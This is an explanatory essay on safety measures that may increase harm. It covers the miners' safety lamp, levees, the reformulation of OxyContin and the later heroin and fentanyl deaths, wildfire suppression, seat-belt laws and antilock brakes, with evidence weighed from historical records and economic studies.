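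This is a problem for part of Buddle's explanation. If the deaths had come mainly from pillars that could be removed only with the lamp, more of the explosions should have started there. The lamp could still have contributed to deaths elsewhere in the same mines. Owners may have been more willing to open a seam like the Bensham if they expected to remove the pillars later, and once it was open, most of the people in it could be working by candlelight.

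### Whether total deaths rose

There were no official statistics on mine deaths before 1851, but John Sykes, a local writer, used newspaper reports to estimate deaths in the north-east. His figures, reproduced in Spartacus Educational's *The Coal Industry in the 19th Century (Classroom Activity)*, show a much larger increase than the committee's.

| Count | Before the lamp | After the lamp | Change |
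|---|---|---|---|
| Commons committee | 447 in 18 years | 538 in 18 years | +20% |
| Sykes | 323 in 1800–14 | 587 in 1815–29 | +82% |

Both counts probably exaggerate the rise. Coroners seldom held inquests on miners until a judge took up the matter in 1814, and newspapers became more willing to report explosions after Felling, so more of the later deaths would have been recorded. Sykes's second period also includes 1815, before any pit had a Davy lamp. A flood at Heaton and an explosion at Newbottle killed more than 130 people that year. If Sykes counted both disasters, the yearly average for 1816 to 1829 was about 50 per cent higher than for 1800 to 1814, rather than 82 per cent higher.

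The committee's two totals differ by only 91 deaths, one fewer than at Felling alone. Deaths also varied widely from year to year. The north-eastern explosions that Galloway lists killed about 81 people in 1817, 4 in 1818 and 2 in 1820. His list totals roughly 525 deaths from 1817 to 1834, close to the committee's 538, so the committee was probably counting mostly the same accidents. Its total leaves out the 102 deaths at Wallsend in 1835. Including them would have doubled the increase.

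James gives a much more favourable measure, the number of miners killed per million tons of coal. In the north-east, this rate rose steeply before 1815, fell just as steeply afterwards and then declined gradually, apart from a bad year in 1844. The rate can fall even if total deaths stayed the same or rose, because the mines produced more coal. In the invented example, too, the risk per miner fell while more miners died.

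Growth in output was too small to reconcile the two accounts completely. The historian Michael Flinn estimated that the north-east produced about 4.5 million tons in 1800, 5.4 million in 1815 and 6.9 million in 1830. Combined with the committee's counts, his estimates imply a fall only from about 5.1 to 4.7 deaths per million tons. The steep fall after 1815 was probably in large part a return to normal after several terrible years, which included the Felling and Newbottle disasters, and an average over 18 years smooths out such a peak.

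The lamp's effect depends on what owners would have done without it. If deaths had grown in line with output, there would have been about 580 in the later period, so the lamp would have saved around 40 lives. But deaths per ton were rising before 1815. The Pitt Rivers Museum explains that steam engines had already let owners dig deeper, where there was more firedamp. If that rate had kept rising without the lamp, the lamp would have saved many more lives.

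On the other hand, if owners would have left the gassiest seams alone without the lamp, as Buddle believed, the later death toll might have been well below 538. But they might instead have sent people into those seams with steel mills, hand-cranked devices that gave light by throwing off sparks. In 1825, miners at Hebburn used one while their safety lamps were cooling, and its sparks caused an explosion that killed four of them.

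Recorded deaths probably rose after the lamp was introduced, but nobody can tell from these records whether more miners died than would have died without it. The lamp could have saved a good number of lives or caused some additional deaths. The records do rule out the hope Buddle expressed when he first saw the lamp in a mine, that "We have at last subdued this monster".

### The neglect of ventilation

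Unlike a safety lamp, ventilation removes the gas. Most collieries in the north-east drew air through the workings with a furnace burning near the bottom of a shaft. More shafts would have let in more air, but they were expensive.

After an explosion at St Hilda colliery killed about fifty people in 1839, a group of citizens in South Shields spent three years studying the causes of mining accidents. According to the Spectator's *Report of the South Shields Committee on Accidents in Coal Mines* (1843), they concluded that no lamp was completely reliable, and that people had trusted lamps "beyond all reasonable bounds" while comparatively neglecting ventilation, which was far more important. In one colliery, a single shaft less than 14 feet across ventilated at least seventy miles of passages. In another, the air was so bad that nobody could take a naked light more than a few yards from the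 bottom of the shafts.

The South Shields committee also tested the Upton and Roberts lamp, which had done best in the Commons committee's experiments. The lamp kept going out, sometimes just because someone carried it at walking pace. No mine in the north had adopted it. The South Shields committee feared that miners would take such risks to keep it lit that it would be more dangerous than the ordinary lamp.

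In an 1845 petition mentioned in Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, 3,000 Durham colliers also blamed poor ventilation for many fatal accidents. A later article, quoted in Spartacus Educational's *The Coal Industry*, called the lamp "a fatal gift" because it let owners send miners to work in air that only its gauze kept from exploding.

It is harder to show that the lamp caused the neglect. Ventilation had been poor before 1816, and it improved afterwards. Boyd notes that in 1813 Buddle considered about 7,000 cubic feet of air a minute enough for a gassy colliery. By 1829 he wanted 18,000 for one of his mines. If owners neglected ventilation, it was by letting the air supply fall behind the size and gassiness of the workings. They also saved a lot of money by sinking fewer shafts, so they might have done the same without the lamp, but the lamp let them keep a badly ventilated mine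 open.

### What made mines safer

Murray and Silvestre, in *Small-scale technologies and European coal mine safety, 1850–1900*, found that the death rate from firedamp explosions in Europe's main coal-producing countries eventually fell, and was close to zero by the late 1890s. Between 1850 and 1900, a mine worker's risk of dying in any accident fell by 50 to 75 per cent in all of these countries except Prussia, where it began to fall only in the 1880s.

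Murray and Silvestre attribute much of this to mechanical fans and better lamps. They found that more fans were associated with fewer deaths from firedamp in France and Prussia. They used the number of fans in earlier years as a check, because owners might have installed fans in response to an accident. The data cover only two countries, and other improvements, such as safer explosives, arrived at about the same time.

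Fans also helped owners mine deeper, so they too made dangerous coal accessible, but here the fall in risk outweighed the growth in mining. French firedamp explosions killed 42 people in 1885. By the turn of the century the yearly number had fallen by about three quarters, although there were two thirds more miners and almost twice as much coal. The risk per miner had therefore fallen by about 85 per cent. By the break-even rule, the number of miners would have had to grow nearly sevenfold to cancel that cut.

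Better ventilation made the old lamps more dangerous, because they could not withstand the draughts it produced. In 1868, 60 per cent of the safety lamps in British mines were still of Davy's type. Belgium had since 1851 required a lamp that could withstand a light breeze. According to Hansard, an explosion in 1886 killed 38 people at Woodend colliery in Lancashire, which generally used Davy lamps. Six years earlier, a royal commission had warned the government that an unshielded Davy lamp was almost certain to cause an accident in a fast current of explosive gas. A law of 1911 in effect abolished even the shielded version by requiring brighter lamps. Tate, who had trusted that version for decades, thought this was a serious mistake.

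Laws on ventilation and shafts addressed the problems that the South Shields committee had identified. An Act of 1860 required British mines to maintain enough ventilation to make gas harmless under normal conditions. In January 1862, part of a pumping engine broke at Hartley colliery in Northumberland and blocked the only shaft, and 204 men and boys died below. Parliament then required mines to have a second way out.

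Murray and Silvestre doubt that regulation did much to reduce deaths. Inspectors often found owners and miners ignoring the rules, and the British Act of 1872 had no clear effect on the death rate. But the rate had already fallen by more than half over the previous two decades, so the earlier Acts may have helped. Their statistical tests cover a French law on trade unions and a German law on inspection, neither of which required a second shaft.

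### Building behind levees

A levee is a bank, usually of earth, that keeps a river off the surrounding land. It stops the frequent small floods that would discourage people from building there. A very large flood can still flow over it or break through, and by then there may be far more buildings to destroy. Geographers call this the levee effect.

In *Human Adjustment to Floods* (1945), the American geographer Gilbert White warned that floods are acts of God but flood losses are "largely acts of man". Congress had made flood control a national responsibility in 1936 and was spending heavily on levees and dams. White wanted planners to compare these with alternatives such as insurance, stronger buildings and different uses of the land. In *Changes in Urban Occupance of Flood Plains in the United States* (1958), he and his colleagues reported that building on flood plains had continued in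 the 17 urban areas they studied, despite this spending.

New Orleans is the best-known later case. Raymond Burby's *Hurricane Katrina and the Paradoxes of Government Disaster Policy* (2006) described it and named the safe development paradox, in which governments can increase the potential for catastrophe by making hazardous land safer. After a hurricane flooded the city in 1965, Congress approved a new system of levees. Government engineers expected 79 per cent of the system's benefits to come from new development that the levees would make possible. Over the next decade, the two main parishes of the city and its suburbs added about 76,000 homes. When Hurricane Katrina broke the defences in 2005, water covered about four fifths of New Orleans, and the storm killed around a thousand people in Louisiana.

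The growth behind these levees was part of the plan, much as Buddle had expected the lamp to open up more coal. Even so, the levees may not have increased total harm, because they kept out smaller floods for forty years. Suppose a levee cuts the chance of a flood from one year in ten to one in a hundred. If each flood does as much harm per resident as before, the population must grow tenfold to cancel the benefit. But water from a broken levee can arrive suddenly, among people who have never had to prepare for it. If such a flood kills four times as large a share of residents, the population only has to reach two and a half times its original size to cancel the benefit.

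*The interplay between structural flood protection, population density, and flood mortality along the Jamuna River, Bangladesh* (Ferdous, Di Baldassarre and colleagues, 2020) compares two urban and two rural areas with different levels of flood protection. Since the 1960s the Jamuna has had a levee on its west bank only, and engineers have maintained some stretches much better than others. Population density had grown more where protection was better, and death rates in the 2017 floods were lower in the less protected areas.

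The finding on deaths is suggestive, but it comes from four places and one year of flooding. Governments tend to protect towns, which differ from the countryside in many other ways. A death rate for a single year also leaves out the deaths that levees prevented in earlier floods. The study is better evidence that protection and settlement grow together than that levees increase deaths overall.

*Reversal of the levee effect towards sustainable floodplain management* (Ding, Lin and colleagues, 2023) compared the growth of urban land across the United States before and after levee construction. Growth sped up by 62 per cent on the protected flood plains and by 29 per cent in the surrounding counties. The increase in the surrounding counties suggests that local development was already picking up when the levees went in. Officials also often build levees where they expect a town to grow, so the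 levees may not have caused all of the difference between the two figures. Ding and colleagues found that the pattern had weakened in recent decades, so it is not inevitable.

People who live behind levees often misunderstand the risk that remains. Jessica Ludy and Matt Kondolf surveyed a new suburb behind levees in Stockton, California, for *Flood risk perception in lands "protected" by 100-year levees* (2012). Most of the residents were well educated, but few understood that their homes could flood. A 100-year levee has a 1 per cent chance each year of facing a flood larger than it was built for, or about 26 per cent over a 30-year mortgage.

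National records give little support to the idea that flood defences usually increase deaths. Paprotny, Sebastian and colleagues (2018) found in *Trends in flood losses in Europe over the past 150 years* that deaths from floods had fallen substantially since 1870, although many more people now live on land that can flood. Better warnings and rescue services explain part of the fall. In the Netherlands, the North Sea flood of 1953 killed more than 1,800 people. The country then built much stronger defences, and no sea flood has caused a comparable disaster since, even though the population behind the defences has grown. The danger there is a rare flood worse than any on record, and past deaths cannot measure that risk.

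### Keeping people out of dangerous places

If protection does harm by drawing people into danger, the direct remedy is to limit how many may enter. The Commons committee of 1835 doubted whether owners could justify working a colliery that would kill fifty or a hundred men every ten or fifteen years, but it proposed no law to stop them.

Floodplain zoning applies such a limit to land. A local authority can forbid new homes in the areas most likely to flood, or keep the land for farms and parks, where a flood does less damage. Elsewhere it can require builders to raise floors above the expected water level. With these rules in place, a levee protects the people who already live on the floodplain without drawing many more there.

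American flood policy relaxes its rules just where the levee effect would be strongest. Since 1968 the federal government has offered flood insurance only in communities that regulate building on land with at least a 1 per cent chance of flooding each year. But if a levee meets the government's standard for protection against a flood of that likelihood, the land behind it no longer counts as a high-risk area, so builders there do not have to raise new houses and lenders do not have to require flood insurance.

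Local officials also have little incentive to impose stricter rules. New houses bring in taxes, while the national government pays for much of the levee and the recovery after a disaster. Burby found that losses were lower where local governments prepared development plans that took hazards into account, and argued that the national government should require such plans in return for its help. Places that plan carefully may be better run in other ways, so the plans probably do not explain all of the difference in losses.

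Zoning works best before people arrive. It cannot easily move a city already built behind a levee, and it is much harder to apply along the Jamuna, where many families depend on the fertile land beside the river and have nowhere safer to go.

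## How removing a milder hazard led to a worse one

The safety lamp and the levee drew people towards a danger that was still there. Other remedies remove only part of a danger, and the harm returns in a more severe form. People who lose one harmful product can switch to a worse one, as many Americans did when the painkiller OxyContin became harder to abuse. Suppressing small harms can also let a larger one build up, as when crews put out every small fire in a forest and the dead wood that accumulates fuels a bigger fire.

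Smokers who drew harder on weak cigarettes stayed with the same product, but people who switch move to one that the designers of the remedy do not control. Similarly, when one AI model refuses a request, the user can turn to a less guarded model. If the substitute is k times as deadly as the original, total deaths rise once more than 1/k of the people who give up the original switch to it. For a substitute four times as deadly, that means more than a quarter of them.

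### The new OxyContin pill

Purdue Pharma introduced OxyContin in 1996. Each pill released up to 80 milligrams of the opioid oxycodone over 12 hours, while the older brand Percocet contained at most 10 milligrams. People could get the whole dose at once by chewing the pill, or by crushing it and then snorting or injecting it, which made addiction and fatal overdose much more likely.

The slow release had itself looked like a safety feature. Alpert, Powell and Pacula (2018), in *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes*, report that officials at the Food and Drug Administration, which approves American medicines, first expected it to make OxyContin less attractive to abusers. The original label said so, and Purdue based its marketing on the claim. In 2007 the company pleaded guilty to misleading people about the risk of addiction.

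In August 2010 Purdue stopped shipping the original OxyContin pill and replaced it with one that turned gummy when crushed. Patients who swallowed it whole got the same pain relief at the same price. People could still take too many pills, and some found ways around the new design, but in national surveys OxyContin misuse fell by about 40 per cent between 2010 and 2014.

Over the same four years, deaths involving heroin rose from 1.0 to 3.4 per 100,000 people, after changing little since 1999. Heroin acts on the body much as oxycodone does, and by 2010 it was cheap and easy to find.

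### Evidence from heroin deaths

The rise in heroin deaths after 2010 does not by itself show that the new pill caused it. Around that time, states were setting up databases to catch patients who collected opioids from several doctors, Florida was closing clinics that sold opioids freely, and Mexican gangs were bringing cheap heroin to suburbs and small towns.

Alpert and colleagues therefore compared states with different rates of OxyContin misuse. Between 2004 and 2009, the share of people who said they had misused the drug in the past year ranged from 0.26 per cent in Illinois to 1.15 per cent in Rhode Island. The new pill should have had the largest effect where misuse had been common, whereas a nationwide change, such as a fall in the price of heroin, should have affected states with high and low misuse alike.

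Before 2010, heroin death rates were almost the same in states with high and low OxyContin misuse, and followed the same trend. The rates diverged from 2011. By 2013, each extra percentage point of earlier OxyContin misuse was associated with about 2.5 more heroin deaths per 100,000 people, compared with an average of about 1 death per 100,000 before the change. Earlier misuse of painkillers in general did not predict the rise, which counts against explanations that apply to opioids in general.

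*How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic* (Evans, Lieber and Power, 2018) tested each month from 2009 to 2011 as the turning point in several national trends. The best fit was August 2010 for oxycodone prescriptions and September 2010 for heroin deaths. None of the seven other opioids the government tracks showed a clear downturn then.

Together, these findings are much stronger evidence than a before-and-after comparison, because any other cause would need to have started in late summer 2010 and done the most damage in the states where people had misused OxyContin most.

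Florida's crackdown is the most plausible rival explanation. Florida received a quarter of American oxycodone shipments in 2009, and its clinics, known as pill mills, attracted buyers from many other states. But most of the crackdown's stronger measures began in the second half of 2011, about a year too late to explain the turning point. Alpert and colleagues also got similar results when they left out the states most affected.

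| States included | Extra heroin deaths per 100,000 in 2013 for each percentage point of earlier OxyContin misuse |
|---|---|
| All | 2.52 |
| All except Florida | 2.73 |
| All except Florida, Kentucky and West Virginia | 2.24 |
| Western states only | 2.73 (much less precise) |

The crackdown may still have added to the rise in heroin deaths later on. By the end of 2014, these deaths had grown 4.5-fold in the states that Florida's clinics probably supplied and 3.5-fold in the others. Evans and colleagues conclude that the crackdown explains at most a quarter of the increase in the states with access to those clinics.

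Compton and colleagues (2016) objected that heroin use was growing before the new pill arrived. Heroin deaths had been rising slowly since 2007, but that does not explain why the rise became so much steeper in 2010.

The new pill's share of the increase is less certain. Alpert and colleagues estimate that without it, the heroin death rate would have grown by 21 per cent between 2010 and 2013, instead of 101 per cent. That estimate is for a state where nobody had misused OxyContin, and no such state existed.

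### Total deaths up to 2013

The new pill backfired only if the extra heroin deaths outnumbered the painkiller deaths it prevented. The two seem to have roughly cancelled out in the first three years. Alpert and colleagues found no clear change in total overdose deaths, though their estimates are too imprecise to rule out a modest rise or fall.

Evans and colleagues write that a heroin death replaced each opioid death that the new pill prevented. That claim is too strong, because their test only failed to rule out one-for-one replacement. They also divided states into four groups by their earlier oxycodone use and heroin deaths, using the deaths as a rough sign of how easy heroin was to buy. After August 2010, combined deaths from heroin and other opioids grew more slowly in every group except the one with high levels of both. The new pill may therefore have saved lives where heroin was scarce,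 although this result is weaker when the data include 2013 and 2014.

Evans and colleagues also give figures that may help explain why the effects could nearly cancel. In a typical year, about 0.15 per cent of people who misused painkillers died of an opioid overdose, compared with about 0.5 per cent of heroin users. Heroin was about 3.3 times as deadly, so total deaths would rise if more than 30 per cent of those who gave up painkillers switched to it. Cicero and Ellis (2015) asked OxyContin users in drug treatment how they had responded to the new pill. A third had replaced OxyContin with other drugs, and 70 per cent of that group, or 23 per cent of all those asked, had chosen heroin.

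This comparison is rough. People in treatment tend to be heavy users, who may have been more likely than others to switch. People who crushed OxyContin probably also ran a higher risk than the average painkiller misuser, which would put the true break-even share above 30 per cent.

Deaths are only part of the harm. About ten times as many people misused painkillers as used heroin, so Evans and colleagues think the total number of people misusing either drug probably fell. But some of those who switched to heroin began injecting and caught diseases such as hepatitis C.

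### Fentanyl and the later deaths

From 2013, dealers increasingly mixed heroin with fentanyl, a synthetic opioid about 50 times as strong. Overdose deaths then rose unevenly across the country. NBER's *The Enduring Impacts of OxyContin Reformulation* reports that between 2009 and 2017 the overdose death rate grew by 27 per 100,000 people in the ten worst-affected states and by less than 1 in the ten least affected.

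In *The Evolving Consequences of OxyContin Reformulation on Drug Overdoses*, Powell and Pacula (2021) extended the comparison of states to 2017 and found that deaths from synthetic opioids had risen most where OxyContin misuse had been most common before 2010. A state with an earlier misuse rate 0.23 percentage points higher, a typical difference between states, had a total overdose death rate 4.7 per 100,000 higher in 2017.

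Deaths involving cocaine followed a similar pattern, but only when the victim had also taken a synthetic opioid. Dealers may have mixed fentanyl into cocaine, or users may have chosen to take both. Powell and Pacula argue more broadly that the new pill sent many customers to a market where nobody checks what a bag contains, and that dealers met the extra demand with cheap fentanyl.

Powell and Pacula estimate that the new pill raised the national overdose death rate by 14 per cent in 2013 and more than doubled it by 2017. The 2017 estimate amounts to about 38,000 of the roughly 70,000 Americans who died of overdoses that year. It again relies on an imaginary state without any OxyContin misuse, and it implies that overdose deaths would have fallen after 2010 without the new pill. They acknowledge that this implied fall may result from extrapolating too far from their data.

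Fentanyl could also have reached the same states for other reasons. Heroin east of the Mississippi was mostly a white powder, which is easier to mix with fentanyl than the sticky black tar sold in the west. Powell and Pacula adjusted for general painkiller misuse and, as a check, for features of each state's population, but these are poor substitutes for the type of heroin sold. Fentanyl later spread through the western states too, so it would probably have reached many heroin users eventually. Even so, because more people were using heroin in 2013, more were exposed when fentanyl arrived.

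Because the new pill was hard to crush, fewer people might start to abuse it, so its supporters could reasonably hope for long-run gains. Powell and Pacula looked for this effect in first-time treatment admissions for opioid problems. These rose faster in states where misuse had been more common before the new pill, and had not begun to fall by 2017. Admissions are slow to reflect a drop in new abuse, because people often use opioids for years before they seek treatment. But Evans and colleagues estimated the eventual benefit at only about 120 fewer deaths a year, using a rough calculation that ignores fentanyl.

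The new pill therefore did not noticeably reduce overdose deaths at first, and it probably increased them later. The evidence that it backfired is stronger than the evidence against the safety lamp or light cigarettes, though the size of the increase is very uncertain. The outcome might have been different if more addicted people had been able to get treatment before the old pill disappeared, which is why Alpert and colleagues recommend treatment with medication. They also expect hard-to-crush pills to work better in countries where opioid abuse is only beginning, because fewer people there would already be looking for a substitute.

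### How putting out small fires favours large ones

Frequent, mild fires once kept many dry forests in the American West fairly open. *Recent high-severity wildfires in a dry-conifer landscape are unprecedented over five centuries* uses scars in tree rings to date fires in the Jemez Mountains of New Mexico. Between 1508 and 1899, a large fire burned there about every three years, and the longest gap was 12 years. The next significant fire did not come until 1977. At the earlier rate, about 20 large fires would have burned in between.

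Sheep and cattle helped start this gap in fires by eating the grass that had carried the flames, and firefighters prolonged it. Without regular fires, needles and fallen branches pile up, and young trees grow densely enough to carry flames from the ground into the crowns of older ones. Putting out one fire therefore makes a later fire more intense and harder to stop.

Firefighting also has an immediate effect that doesn't depend on fuel. Crews can usually stop fires that start in cool, damp or calm weather but can do little against those that start in a hot, dry wind, so the fires that escape are mostly extreme. Mark Kreider, a forest researcher at the University of Montana, writes in The Invading Sea that only 2 per cent of American wildfires escape, and that these account for about 98 per cent of the area burned in a typical year.

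Records from the southern Rocky Mountains show the same difference. *Fire lines adjacent to aspen are unlikely to hold during extreme burning* covers 36 fires between 2019 and 2023, of which the four largest burned 84 per cent of the total area. Fire lines, the strips that crews clear to stop the flames, failed 18 per cent of the time in the smaller fires, and the combined figures imply a failure rate of 43 per cent in the four largest.

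### A simulation of firefighting

Researchers have almost no forests without firefighting for comparison, so Kreider, Higuera and colleagues (2024) simulated millions of fires in *Fire suppression makes wildfires more severe and accentuates impacts of climate change*. They ran each fire under several levels of firefighting, keeping the weather and fuel the same. At the maximum level, crews reached a fire within an hour and stopped most mild fires, but almost none above a certain intensity.

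In the model, the share of each fire that burned severely was more than twice as high under maximum firefighting as under none. Average severity rose by 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 3. Without firefighting, the same increase would take 102 years of either climate change or fuel build-up. The climate figure assumes very high greenhouse gas emissions, and with slower warming the increase would take even longer.

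| Simulated result | No firefighting | Maximum firefighting |
|---|---|---|
| Share of burned area from the largest 1% of fires | 4% | 91% |
| Time for burned area to double as the climate dries | 39 years | 14 years |
| Time for burned area to double as fuel builds up | 94 years | 19 years |

The model is simple. Every fire burns on the same slope through continuous fuel, with the wind from one direction, and crews never run short of people or equipment. Earlier fires do not affect later ones, so the comparison omits the extra fuel that builds up when fires are put out. Kreider and colleagues reasonably think this omission makes their estimate of the harm too low.

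In the model, firefighting does not increase the total area that burns severely, because crews can only make a given fire smaller. These results are therefore not evidence of backfire. Removing the mildest fires raises the average severity of the rest even if none of them becomes worse. Burned area doubles faster under maximum firefighting because it starts from a much lower level.

By the break-even rule, if firefighting doubles the severe share of burned area, the severely burned area still falls as long as total burned area drops by more than half. In another simulation, *How Fire History, Fire Suppression Practices and Climate Change Affect Wildfire Regimes*, strong firefighting in a Mediterranean landscape cut burned area by up to 89 per cent. With a cut that large, the severely burned area would still fall by 78 per cent if the severe share doubled. The two models describe different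 places, so this is only an illustration, but it suggests that firefighting increases severe burning mainly by letting fuel build up.

### Severe fire in the Sierra Nevada

Some of the best evidence on whether the total has risen comes from California. *High-severity burned area and proportion exceed historic conditions in Sierra Nevada, California* (Williams, Safford and Enstice, 2023) compares fires in seven types of forest from 1984 to 2020 with estimates for the period before American settlement. According to UC Davis, much more land burned each year before 1850 than today, but less than 10 per cent of it burned severely, compared with up to 43 per cent in recent years.

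At those shares, more land burns severely than it used to once the total burned area passes about 23 per cent of its old level. Williams and colleagues found that severe fire now exceeds historical levels in area as well as in share, so the total has passed that threshold.

Firefighting is only one of the things that changed between the periods being compared. The climate has warmed, loggers have removed many of the large trees that best survive fire, and governments stopped Native people from setting the small fires that had kept some forests open. Nobody has measured how much severe fire there would be today if crews had let more of the milder fires burn.

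Firefighting has probably increased severe fire in dry forests that used to burn often. The evidence does not show that it has increased the total harm from wildfire, because crews have also saved many homes and lives over the past century. The argument that firefighting makes wildfire worse is weaker still for forests that naturally burn only once a century or less, because a few decades of firefighting have less effect on how much fuel builds up there.

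### Burning on purpose

Crews can remove accumulated fuel directly with a prescribed burn, in which they clear the edges of an area and light a fire in mild weather. In dry western forests, wildfires usually do less damage where crews have recently done this, especially if they thinned the trees first. The benefit fades as fuel builds up again, so crews have to repeat the work.

Managers can also let some natural fires spread and concentrate on stopping the more intense ones. When Kreider and colleagues simulated this policy, the share of each fire that burned severely was about 17 per cent lower than with no firefighting. They also cite lower severity in protected areas, where crews put out fewer fires, though these areas differ from other forests in many ways. In the University of Montana's *New UM Study Reveals Unintended Consequences of Fire Suppression* (2024), their colleague Philip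 Higuera says that accepting more fires where it is safe matters as much as reducing fuel or addressing global warming. The simulation supports this for average severity, but it did not measure damage to homes or health.

Neither approach is easy to adopt after decades of firefighting. The fuel is still there, so a fire that would once have been mild can now get out of control. In May 2000 a prescribed burn in the Jemez Mountains escaped and destroyed more than 200 homes in Los Alamos. Frequent small fires also produce smoke, and many people expect crews to put out every fire they see.

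Prescribed burning also remains limited where it is needed most, in the western forests where fuel has built up for a century. *Application of the wildland fire emissions inventory system to estimate fire emissions* reports that prescribed fires covered 182,000 hectares of American forest in 2020, about 8 per cent of the forest area in the government's record of larger fires, which misses many small burns. Most of the prescribed burning was in the East, particularly the South.

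## Where safety devices reduced harm despite riskier behaviour

The safety lamp, the light cigarette and the hard-to-crush pill attract attention because they may have increased harm. Other safety devices reduced total harm even though they also led people to take more risks. Researchers call this extra risk-taking "risk compensation" and have studied it most closely in cars.

### Peltzman's claim about car safety

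In the mid to late 1960s the US government made several safety features compulsory in new cars, including seat belts, padded instrument panels, dual brakes and energy-absorbing steering columns. Engineering studies implied that road deaths would have been about 20 per cent higher without such equipment. The economist Sam Peltzman looked for this benefit in 1975 and concluded that "auto safety regulation has not affected the highway death rate" (quoted in Fraser Institute's *Regulation*, 2023).

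Peltzman assumed that drivers accept a higher risk of death in exchange for the benefits of driving fast or carelessly, such as a shorter trip or a thrill. Safety equipment lowers that risk, so they drive faster. Vrolix (2006) explains in *Behavioural Adaptation, Risk Compensation, Risk Homeostasis and Moral Hazard in Traffic Safety* that the extra speed may offset only part of the equipment's benefit. The equipment doesn't protect pedestrians, so any extra speed only makes them worse off.

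To test this, Peltzman used American accident data from 1947 to 1972. He related the death rate before the new rules to income, alcohol, speed, the number of young drivers, the cost of accidents and a time trend. He then projected how many people would have died without the rules and compared that with the actual number. Fewer vehicle occupants died than he had projected, but more pedestrians and motorcyclists did, and more accidents damaged only property.

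The projection is the weak point, because an error of 3 per cent a year in Peltzman's estimate of the trend would, after six years, be about as large as the whole expected benefit. Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, objected that Peltzman had combined death rates that should be separate and used poor proxies for some causes. After Robertson corrected for these problems, the model indicated that the rules had reduced deaths.

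Other economists also found less risk compensation than Peltzman had. *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior* (Garbacz, 1985) used richer data and found little or none. *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (Crandall and Graham, 1984) found that more pedestrians and cyclists had died, but far fewer than were saved inside cars. *Buckle up or slow down?* (Chirinko and Harper, 1993) estimated a larger but imprecise offset that left only a modest benefit.

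The psychologist Gerald Wilde made a stronger claim than Peltzman. Under his theory of risk homeostasis, people adjust their behaviour to keep the danger they feel at a target level, so no safety device could reduce deaths for long unless it also changed that target. Wilde's supporters cite Sweden's switch from driving on the left to the right in 1967. Accidents fell sharply while drivers were nervous, then returned to their old level within about a year. But this shows only that extra caution wears off as people get used to a change.

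### Seat-belt laws

Laboratory evidence suggests that seat belts prevent 40 to 50 per cent of deaths among front-seat occupants in crashes. Experiments also suggest that people drive faster when they wear belts. In one described by Vrolix, go-kart drivers sped up when they put on a belt after driving without one. In a Dutch trial, people who did not normally wear belts drove faster on a motorway when they had to wear one.

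Cohen and Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, examined whether such behaviour causes deaths. They used data on belt use and road deaths in every American state from 1983 to 1997, when nearly all the states passed seat-belt laws. Some earlier researchers had simply compared belt use with deaths, which can make belts look harmful because people are more likely to wear them when driving is dangerous. Cohen and Einav avoided this problem by using only the changes in belt use that the laws caused.

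"The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities" (Cohen and Einav, 2003) estimated that each additional percentage point of belt use saved 136 lives a year. Raising use from 68 to 90 per cent would save an estimated 1,500 to 3,000 lives a year, depending on the form of the statistical model. Belt use had no clear effect on deaths among pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists.

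The government had expected the same increase in belt use to save 5,536 lives, roughly two to four times as many. Compensation may be one reason for the gap. Counts of deaths outside cars can't rule it out, because they don't include deaths from risks that drivers impose only on themselves, such as running off the road. Another possible reason is that the most reckless drivers are the least likely to obey the law.

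*Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities* (Anderson, Liang and Sabia, 2022) repeated the analysis with data up to 2019. Laws that let police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt reduced occupant deaths by 5 to 9 per cent. Weaker laws, which police could enforce only after stopping a driver for something else, had smaller and less certain effects. Most estimates showed no effect on deaths among people outside cars, but some that gave more weight to populous states showed that these deaths rose when a state strengthened its law.

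Even so, compensation would have to be very large to cancel the benefit. In Cohen and Einav's data, about 35,000 vehicle occupants and 5,000 other people died each year. A 5 to 9 per cent fall in occupant deaths would save 1,750 to 3,150 lives, so deaths among other people would have to rise by 35 to 63 per cent to offset it. William Evans and John Graham (1991), who did find compensation, estimated that deaths rose by only 3 per cent for motorcyclists, 9 per cent for pedestrians and 14 per cent for cyclists in states with the weaker laws.

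### Taxis and racing cars

Compensation was much stronger among taxi drivers in Munich. In the early 1980s, researchers there tested antilock brakes, which keep the wheels from locking so a driver can steer while braking hard. *Improved safety through improved technical measures*, by Aschenbrenner and Biehl (1994), reports that the researchers randomly assigned drivers to taxis with or without these brakes. Random assignment matters because cautious people may be more likely to buy safer cars.

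The taxis with antilock brakes had slightly more accidents than those without, though the difference could easily have been chance. According to Vrolix, the drivers with antilock brakes went faster, turned more sharply, kept to their lanes less accurately and got into more near-collisions. Similarly, taxi drivers in Oslo with antilock brakes stayed an average of 2.2 seconds behind the car ahead, compared with 2.8 seconds for those without.

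Antilock brakes made little difference to the total number of fatal crashes among American cars. Cars with them hit fewer pedestrians but ran off the road more often. The brakes reduced the number of less serious crashes by about 6 per cent.

Racing drivers also take more risks when their cars become safer. Sobel and Nesbit (2007) studied NASCAR, the main American stock car racing series, in *Automobile Safety Regulation and the Incentive to Drive Recklessly*. According to a racing news report, Jayski's *Study* (2007), they found that safer cars led to more accidents but fewer injuries overall.

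NASCAR made head-and-neck restraints compulsory in 2001, after the driver Dale Earnhardt died in a crash. *Rubbin' Is Racin'* (Pope and Tollison, 2010) found that the restraints almost eliminated serious injuries to drivers, but the number of accidents per race rose. This put spectators and pit crews, whom the restraints did not protect, in more danger.

In Formula One, riskier driving may have fully cancelled the benefit of safety changes. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* estimates that the changes between 1963 and 1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged on average. But so few drivers raced that the data probably cannot rule out a moderate benefit or harm.

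Racing drivers have unusually strong reasons to take more risk. Their pay and reputation depend on beating one another, so a slightly faster corner can be worth a lot of money. When one driver uses a safer car to go faster, the others have to do the same or lose. Racing drivers also know well what their equipment can do. A commuter gains only a minute or two by speeding and may get a fine. Taxi drivers fall in between, because a faster trip lets them pick up the next passenger sooner.

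### Commercial aviation

In 1929 American airlines had 51 fatal crashes, about one for every million miles flown. Only 61 people died, because planes were small and few people flew. Better engines, radio navigation and air traffic control later made flying safe enough for the general public, and total deaths rose as airlines carried more people. In 1972, one of the worst years on record, more than 2,000 people died in airline crashes worldwide. Few people would have flown at the risk of 1929, so most of these crashes were possible only because flying had become much safer.

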